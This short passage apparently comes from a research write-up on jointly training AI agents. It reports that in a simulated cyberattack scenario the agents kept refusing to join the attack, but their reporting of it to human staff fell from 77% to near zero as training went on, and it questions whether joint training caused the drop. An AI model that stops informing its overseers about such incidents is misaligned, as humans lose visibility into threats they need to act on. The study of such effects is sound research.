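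Without this comparison, it is also unclear whether joint training caused a decline in one safety measure. In a simulated scenario, the researchers tested whether agents would take part in a cyberattack and whether they would report it to human staff. The agents refused to take part throughout training, but the share of runs in which any agent reported the cyberattack fell from 77% at step 50 to between 0% and 3% from step 150 onward. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the organisation. A model trained alone on the same tasks would not have been rewarded for this either, so its reporting might also have declined.
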